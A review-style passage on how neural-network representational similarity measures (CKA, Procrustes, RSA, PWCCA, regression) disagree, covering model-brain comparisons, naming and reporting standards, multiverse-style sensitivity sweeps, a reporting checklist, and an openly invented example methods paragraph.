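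The results for BERT on film reviews show how much the ranking depends on the test. The column for random labels gives the area under a precision-recall curve, and the others give rank correlations. Higher is better in every column.

| Measure | Accuracy differences | Prediction differences | Random labels | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, rescaled to norm 1 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
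| Procrustes, not rescaled | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

The first two columns use the same ten networks. Two networks can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different sentences, so accuracy is a coarse standard for judging a measure. The benchmark of Ding and colleagues has the same weakness.

PWCCA's negative correlations mean that it rated networks as more alike when their predictions differed more. This is probably because the test used too few inputs. It used the 872 sentences in the dataset's validation set, and the layer has 768 neurons in each network. Unless some neurons are redundant, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations between any two networks must equal 1, whatever the networks have learned. The result is therefore weak evidence against PWCCA when there are enough inputs.

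The two Procrustes rows differ only in one preprocessing step, rescaling, which determines whether Procrustes does better than CKA at detecting random labels. Rescaling had the opposite effect in GraphSAGE, a graph network, where the Procrustes correlation with prediction differences was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it, compared with 0.58 for CKA. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the size of the responses may carry meaning in some networks. Response size may also reflect a side effect of training, in which case a measure could pass the random-label test by detecting a difference in the size of the responses but none in their arrangement.

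By contrast, the benchmark lists ordinary and angular Procrustes distance as separate measures, but their results are identical in every test shown. After rescaling, one is an increasing function of the other, so they always rank pairs of networks in the same order.

### Separating families of models

Jialin Wu and coworkers, in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used another standard. They took 35 vision models trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes and grouped them by architecture and training method. They then calculated how far apart the scores within and between families were:

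d′ = (average within families − average between families) / √(average of the two variances)

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

The researchers point out that separation falls as the mapping between networks becomes more flexible, from matching neurons to rotation to any linear map. Flexibility cannot fully explain the differences in separation, because CKA and Procrustes similarity are both unchanged by rotation. The researchers also fitted the rotation on some images and averaged the correlations of individual neurons on others. This differs from the usual Procrustes score and may account for part of the gap between 3.91 and 2.96.

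A similar pattern appeared in brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. RSA, CKA and soft matching distinguished visual regions better than linear regression did. The researchers left out SVCCA and PWCCA because having many voxels and few images had inflated their scores.

They also used similarity network fusion, a method from genetics, to merge all seven measures into one network of similarities. The method repeatedly strengthens links that several measures support and weakens the rest. The merged scores reached a d′ of 12.42 for the models and 21.45 for the brain regions. These values are partly due to the method sharpening clusters, a step that was not applied to the single measures or to their plain average. Applying the same sharpening to RSA alone would show how much the other measures add.

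RSA alone roughly separated convolutional networks from transformers. When scores from several measures were merged, however, convolutional networks trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to convolutional networks trained with labels. An analyst could therefore conclude from RSA alone that architecture matters more, but from the merged scores that training method does. Since the benchmark's model families depend on both, separating the families well does not show which conclusion is right.

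### Rankings of models by likeness to the brain

In comparisons with brains, the correct ranking of models is unknown. Soni, Srivastava and coworkers argued in *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure* (2024) that the measure strongly affects which networks appear most brain-like. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2024 comparison of many models in which ridge regression scores correlated with RSA scores at 0.73 and with CKA scores at 0.67, while RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means that RSA and CKA put about 28% of model pairs in opposite orders.

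RSA and CKA are equivalent when their distances, centering and comparison match, so their disagreement must come from these settings. Their disagreement with regression could remain even with matched settings, because regression allows stretching. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that duplicated features or uneven sampling of neurons could also cause such differences.

*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports an average correlation of only 0.198 among 69 scores for 80 vision models. Most of the scores come from Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well models match primate brains and behaviour. The low correlation is only weak evidence about the effect of the choice of formula, because the scores also differ in brain region, images, and whether they concern neurons or behaviour.

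The rule for combining scores can change the ranking too. Brain-Score averages a neural and a behavioural score, and the behavioural scores vary more. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the original. Standardizing the scores before averaging changed the ranking much less, with a correlation of 0.92.

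Published trends also conflict. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Brain-Score rises with ImageNet accuracy and then levels off, while a study using RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. The studies used different data, so the conflict can't be attributed to the measure without computing both measures on the same models and recordings.

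In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on a task that monkeys had also performed. The networks combined three architectures with three activation functions. They were compared with recordings from the monkeys' brains. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the brain, and whether most of them scored better than altered copies of the recordings.

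### Raising a score without the task information

Cloos and colleagues also examined how high a score must be before it is informative. They started with a matrix of random numbers, the same shape as a brain recording, and adjusted it step by step to raise one similarity score. As the score rose, they trained a classifier to read a task variable from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. They recorded the score at which the classifier had closed 90% of the gap between chance and its accuracy on the real recording.

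For one recording from the prefrontal cortex, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but more than 0.8 was needed for a recording from the frontal eye field during a similar task. For the frontal eye field data, CKA and unregularized regression scores approached 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recording.

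The variance of the task signal explains much of this. Cloos and colleagues show that replacing component k of a dataset with noise of equal variance leaves these similarities to the original:

linear CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ²

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ

Suppose a recording has one component of variance 10 and a weaker component that carries the task variable. An artificial dataset that reproduces only the strong component gets these scores. The angular score rescales the angle so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle.

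| Variance of the task component | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A CKA of 0.95 requires the task signal in the first case but is easy to reach without it in the other two. So no single threshold works for every recording, even with one measure. But Cloos and colleagues could predict the score at which each component would appear by replacing the recordings with random data that had the same variances.

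Regression scores also depend on settings. The prefrontal dataset has 1,080 rows and 448 columns, so unregularized regression on random numbers explains about 40% of its variance. Testing on held-out conditions removes this advantage. But for some ridge strengths, cross-validated regression still gave scores near 1 to data with less task information than the recording.

The researchers then optimized two scores at once to see which combinations were possible. For the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score and a high score for unregularized regression, but a high score on either of those did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. When regression was regularized and cross-validated, its score could vary independently of the Procrustes score, so a high Procrustes score no longer guaranteed a high regression score.

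These experiments show that a high score can coexist with missing task information, but they do not show that trained models often have this problem. A network that performs the task must represent the relevant variables somewhere, whereas the artificial data did not have to support any task. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which components appeared may also depend on the optimization method.

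### Matching scores with differently organized neurons

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) ask whether two networks with matching scores also organize their neurons in the same way. What they call the decoding side is the arrangement of inputs in the space of neural responses. On the encoding side, each neuron is a point, and neurons with similar responses lie close together. These points may form separate clusters or a continuous spread.

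Researchers trained a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, with an extra training objective that pushed its neurons to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98%. They compared networks trained with and without this objective, using 20 random seeds for each. To compare encoding, they applied Gromov-Wasserstein distance to the neurons instead of the inputs.

| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Specialized neurons |
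|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The specialized networks also used more separate pathways for each digit and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%). The evidence for the difference in accuracy is weak, because it was significant for the average over several blur levels but not for any single level.

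The standard measures did respond to a stronger version of the change. When the extra objective was five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, lower than the usual scores between ordinary networks with different seeds. The scores in the table therefore describe a moderate change that affected the arrangement of inputs no more than a new seed would.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are designed to be unaffected by rotation, but a rotation can turn specialized neurons into mixed ones. This is why they failed to detect specialization, and better centering or debiasing would not help. The study's eight standard metrics did not include soft matching, which compares individual neurons and should respond to such a change, so the experiment does not show that similarity measures in general miss specialization.

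In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that 5% of the neurons were enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum, even when they picked the neurons at random. This need not conflict with the finding that small samples lower CKA. If the responses have a participation ratio of 10, comparing 57 neurons with the full population lowers CKA only to about 0.93.

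The researchers say that their results do not invalidate the standard measures. Their own method has not yet passed a comparable test, because they did not check it against known differences between the circuits of a model and a brain. The method also requires several processing steps, each with its own settings, before it computes any distance.

### Error or different questions

These disagreements could mean that some measures are wrong and that researchers should correct or discard them. This explanation fits the cases where matching the settings would remove the disagreement. With 872 inputs and 768 neurons, PWCCA scores mostly reflect chance matches, and RSA and CKA disagree only when their settings differ. Neither case shows that the networks are alike in one respect and different in another.

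The other reading is that the measures capture different properties. This fits the disagreement between CKA and Gromov-Wasserstein distance over specialized neurons, where the networks arrange their inputs similarly but divide the processing among their neurons differently. It also fits regression, which is asymmetric. The Transmitter notes that a network may predict a brain recording well even if the recording does not predict the network. Averaging such scores would hide these differences.

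The distinction between a measure and a setting is partly a matter of naming. CCA and linear CKA correspond to the two extremes of the ridge parameter κ, so an analyst can attribute a reversal in model rankings between them to a change of measure or a change of regularization.

Even if the measures answer different questions, some may suit a given question better than others. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, 2025) treat each measure as a separate test of likeness to the brain, but recommend the strictest class of mappings that suits the scientific question. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, 2025) use data to choose that class, by looking for mappings that align individuals of the same species. The resulting mappings predicted neural activity accurately and also distinguished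 between brain areas, so good predictions do not always require a flexible mapping.

Benchmarks based on behaviour give a weaker basis for choosing a measure. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) requires differences in behaviour to correspond to differences in representation. This is reasonable when behaviour is the subject of the study, but two networks can reach the same behaviour in different ways. Davari and colleagues changed CKA drastically with almost no effect on accuracy. A measure that detects such differences would score lower on a behavioural benchmark even if the differences are real.

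The choice of measure also matters more when the competing representations are closely matched. In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations similarly but agreed less on the 16 trained and spectral ones. Khaous and Wisniewski report that, among those 16, CKA moved an audio codec and a music model up the ranking and a supervised speech model down.

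## Naming, reporting and checking a similarity result

To tell whether two papers disagree because of the measure, readers need to know which measure each paper used, and the name in the methods section often doesn't tell them. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code behind five papers and needed 12 names for everything called CKA.

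### Twelve measures under one name

Each of their names specifies the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the form of the result, which they call the scoring method. For example, "cka-kernel_linear-hsic_gretton-score" is linear CKA with the biased estimator of Gretton and coworkers, given as a similarity. Replacing "score" with "dist_angular" gives the arccosine of CKA, which is an angle. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that Ding and colleagues reported 1 − CKA. The published value for the same two networks could therefore be 0.9 (CKA), 0.1 (1 − CKA) or 0.45 (the angle in radians).

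The form of the result, such as a similarity score or an angle, matters least because anyone can convert it later. Converting it doesn't change which of two pairs of networks is more alike, but it can change which of two groups is more alike on average. Suppose one group of models has pairwise CKA scores of 0.99 and 0.50, and another has two scores of 0.76. The second group is more alike by average CKA (0.76 against 0.745), but the first is more alike by average angle (0.59 against 0.71 radians).

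A similarity score computed with one kernel or estimator cannot be converted afterwards into the score another would give. When Cloos and colleagues plotted variants of CKA against each other across many datasets, they found no consistent relation.

A naming convention can be judged by two numbers. Its complexity is the number of distinct names divided by the number of implementations. Its consistency error is the mean squared difference between the scores that implementations with the same name give on the same data. The test data were 100 pairs of matrices with 40 inputs and 20 features, each a random matrix and a copy with added noise. The estimator matters at this size, since two unrelated Gaussian matrices score about 0.33 with the biased estimator and about zero with the unbiased one. Calling everything "CKA" gave the lowest complexity but a large error, and dropping any one of the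 name's three parts also caused errors. With all three parts, the error was zero and there were still fewer names than implementations.

Cloos and colleagues built these names by starting with short ones and adding a part whenever two implementations with the same name gave different results. Their software repository covers about 100 measures from 14 packages, and users can add their own versions and compare them with existing ones.

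They decline to set a final standard because they expect new variants to appear and best practice to change. Caution is also warranted because programs that agree on small Gaussian matrices may disagree on data with extreme outliers. The names also describe only the function that computes the score. The repository centers the data separately when a function expects centered data, so two papers could report a Procrustes distance under the same full name even if only one of them centered its data.

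### What researchers ask authors to report

Muttenthaler and colleagues divide a comparison into five parts: the data, the two systems, the measurements, any further processing of the measurements, and the formula for the score. The name of a measure covers only the formula. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, the name mKNN leaves out the captioned images, the vision model and language model, the use of activations from every layer, and the processing of those activations by averaging over tokens and clipping extreme values.

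In their survey of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues advise researchers to choose a measure by first deciding which transformations the comparison should ignore, and to consider how the models were trained. For example, a measure that uses Euclidean distance may be unsuitable if training compared inputs by angle. They also recommend comparing the networks' outputs as well as their representations. Their advice on choosing a measure is general because few studies have tested when each measure applies.

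*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) states that brain researchers often give no explicit reason for their choice of measure. The paper recommends comparing a model's score with the similarity between two brains. This reference similarity needs a correction for unrecorded neurons. The paper also recommends checking whether the model reproduces the pattern of similarities across brain regions.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, address whether a ranking of models would hold for other people and other images. They estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, but resampling people and images together counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose people contribute a variance of 1 to a model's score, images 4 and noise 2, so the true variance is 7. Resampling only people gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling only images gives 4 + 2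 = 6. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 · 2 = 11. The corrected estimate combines the three results:

2 · (3 + 6) − 11 = 7

In recordings from mouse visual cortex, this correction estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more images and slightly overstated it with fewer. Schütt and colleagues provide the correction in a Python toolbox for RSA.

They also leave out comparisons between two copies of the same image, which resampling inevitably produces. This step matters for debiased CKA too, because repeated inputs bring back the bias that the estimator removes.

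Researchers also differ on what to compare a score with. Gröger and colleagues use the upper end of the shuffled scores as zero. Schütt and colleagues consider chance easy to beat, because physically similar images tend to be similar in any representation. They recommend comparing models with one another and with a noise ceiling, the score the true model would reach given the noise in the data. The two recommendations are compatible, since the shuffled scores set the bottom of the scale and the noise ceiling sets the top.

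A calibrated score depends on the chosen threshold, so Gröger and colleagues also report a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 500 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. That may be too high when a study tests many pairs of models. With 204 pairs and the study's correction for multiple tests, a test with 500 shuffles can detect similarity only if at least nine pairs reach this minimum p. Detecting a single similar pair would take 4,079 shuffles. You et al. adopted the calibration method later in 2026.

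Khaous and Wisniewski add a checklist, much of which comes from mistakes in their own vowel study. They had computed cosine distances in single precision, which was too coarse for vowels with nearly identical representations. Switching to double precision changed one layer's score from 0.794 to 0.891, but no score at the layers they reported changed by more than 0.0066. One of their automated test suites had passed because it contained no tests. They had also not recorded which vowel recording each stored representation came from, so their test of the duration filter covered few representations.

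Another item on the list is the score's resolution, the smallest difference it can show between models. With k categories there are m = k(k − 1)/2 distances, and without ties, Spearman's correlation between two lists of m distances changes in steps of 12/(m(m² − 1)). For five categories the step is about 0.012, and four of the models had the same score.

### Where the advice conflicts

The recommendations conflict most clearly over which layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues allow authors to report the best layer pair if they repeat the search on shuffled data. Khaous and Wisniewski ask authors to use the same relative depth in every model or state that they did not. Klabunde and colleagues suggest comparing all layers for detail or a few selected ones to save time. Calibrating the best pair can hide a trend, so layers fixed in advance are better for a ranking.

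Klabunde and colleagues also recommend using diverse inputs when results are meant to generalize. But broad categories can dominate CKA when the inputs are diverse, so an author can report results for both a broad and a narrow set of inputs.

Calibration sets every score below the threshold to zero, while debiased estimates keep their negative values. Setting low scores to zero does little harm for a single pair of models, but it hides real similarity in an average over many weakly similar pairs. The uncalibrated debiased scores are more useful for such averages.

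Muttenthaler et al. and Feather et al. recommend using several measures. This is useful if the author says which measure fits the claim. Otherwise, using five measures gives the author five chances to find a favourable result.

Researchers wrote these recommendations for other researchers. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that the ReSi benchmark does not test how preprocessing or each measure's parameters affect its results. A high rank in the benchmark therefore applies to a measure with the particular settings tested.

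### Running a sensitivity sweep

Even a complete methods section describes only one combination of settings. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a brain-imaging project in which seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same data, chose seventy different workflows and reported different results. A sensitivity sweep, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis, runs the analysis under all defensible combinations of settings.

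*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies the method to a study of children's relationships in school classes. One hypothesis held under the alternative analyses. Another was that children with similar levels of helpful behaviour are more likely to be friends, and support for it depended mainly on how the analyst measured that similarity.

For a representational similarity measure, the sweep has five steps:

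1. State the claim as an order or a trend, such as "A is closer to C than B is".
2. List the settings that the claim leaves open, such as the estimator, the treatment of outliers, κ or the number of components, σ or k/n, the inputs and the layers. Keep only options that are defensible before anyone sees the results. Plain CCA with more neurons than inputs does not qualify, for example.
3. Run every combination, and recompute all the scores in the claim each time.
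4. Compute the difference between the two scores, with an interval from resampling the inputs for both comparisons together. If the interval excludes zero, the claim either holds or reverses. If it includes zero, the result is undecided.
5. Report how many combinations fall into each group, and which settings the exceptions share.

Changing one setting at a time is not enough to show that a ranking is stable. Suppose A leads B by 0.03, and debiasing and clipping each reduce the lead by 0.02. A stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both.

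Khaous and Wisniewski separate two effects of each setting. The common effect is the average shift in score across the models, and the differential effect is the variance of that shift between models. Only a setting with a differential effect can change how the models rank.

The share of combinations that support a claim depends on which options the analyst lists, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. In the worked example with networks X, Y and Z, the order reverses at κ of about 0.42. Testing κ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 puts Y closer to X in one case out of three, while testing 0.1, 1 and 10 puts it closer in two out of three. The reversal point is the same for both sets of values, so it is worth reporting too. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) similarly distinguishes multiverse methods, which show how an estimate varies, from decision-valued maps,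 which show where the conclusion changes.

Some options change what a measure compares as well as how it is computed. For example, mKNN compares close neighbours at k/n = 0.001 and broad groups at 0.1. A share pooled across both settings would describe neither, so the author should report them separately.

Few studies of similarity measures come close to testing every combination of settings. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) first used CKA to test whether networks become more alike as they become more robust, then repeated the test with Procrustes similarity, Jaccard similarity and a measure from topology. All four measures gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be specific to CKA, but the comparison does not test whether the result depends on other choices, such as the inputs.

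Khaous and Wisniewski go further, examining seven analysis choices and comparing measures, but they mostly change one setting at a time. No published study appears to test all the main settings of a similarity measure in combination.

A sweep takes a lot of computation, so a quick check that predicts which settings matter would be useful. Khaous and Wisniewski tried two such checks, and neither predicted how the settings affected the comparison. Of the ten predictions they registered before running their analyses, five were wrong, four were partly right and one was not tested.

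Researchers should also fix the list of settings before they see the results. Late in their study, Khaous and Wisniewski noticed that two models they had grouped as self-supervised had been trained with transcriptions. They kept the grouping as registered and reported how much the result depended on that grouping.

### A checklist

| What to report or check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
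| Kernel and width, HSIC estimator, form of the result, software version | Two papers give different scores under one name |
| Number of inputs, number of neurons and participation ratio for each system | A wide network scores high by chance |
| Every processing step in order, including averaging, clipping, centering and scaling | A shared mean or a few outliers determine the score |
| The inputs, the rule for excluding any, and how they are grouped | The ranking holds only for the chosen inputs |
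| k/n, or σ relative to the median distance | Two scores describe agreement at different scales |
| The rule for choosing layers, fixed in advance | Deeper models get more chances at a high score |
| Scores for shuffled inputs, with the same search over layers and any groups of related inputs taken into account | Chance similarity passes for real similarity |
| A reference, such as two brains or two random seeds, and a correction for unrecorded neurons | Nobody can tell whether 0.4 is high or low |
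| An interval for the difference between scores, from resampling whatever the claim generalizes to | The ranking changes with new images or new people |
| Numerical precision and the smallest possible step in the score | Rounding or ties decide the order |
| Identifiers for inputs and model versions, and random seeds | Nobody can repeat or extend the analysis |
| Results of the sweep, with the settings that reverse the claim | An equally defensible analysis gives the opposite answer |

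The following methods paragraph is invented, as are its networks and results:

> We compared networks A and B with network C on 10,000 photographs drawn at random from a public collection. The supplement lists the files, model versions and random seeds. We used the last layer before the output, which has 768 neurons in A and C and 1,024 in B. The participation ratios were 41, 35 and 58 for A, B and C. We centered each neuron's responses and did not clip or rescale them. We computed linear CKA in double precision with the unbiased HSIC estimator and report it as a similarity. A scored 0.62 with C and B scored 0.55, a difference of 0.07 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.09, from 2,000 bootstrap samples of the photographs, excluding comparisons between copies of the same photograph). All 1,000 shuffled scores were below 0.001, and two copies of C with different starting weights scored 0.81. Before computing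 any scores, we listed 36 combinations of settings: three image sets (all, animals only, objects only), two treatments of outliers (none, clipping), two layers (middle, last) and three kernels (linear, and Gaussian with σ at 0.4 and 1 times the median distance). A was closer to C in 29 combinations, and three were undecided. B was closer in the other four, which were all the combinations that used only animal photographs and the narrower Gaussian kernel. We therefore claim that A is closer to C in overall layout, but not in how it arranges similar animals.
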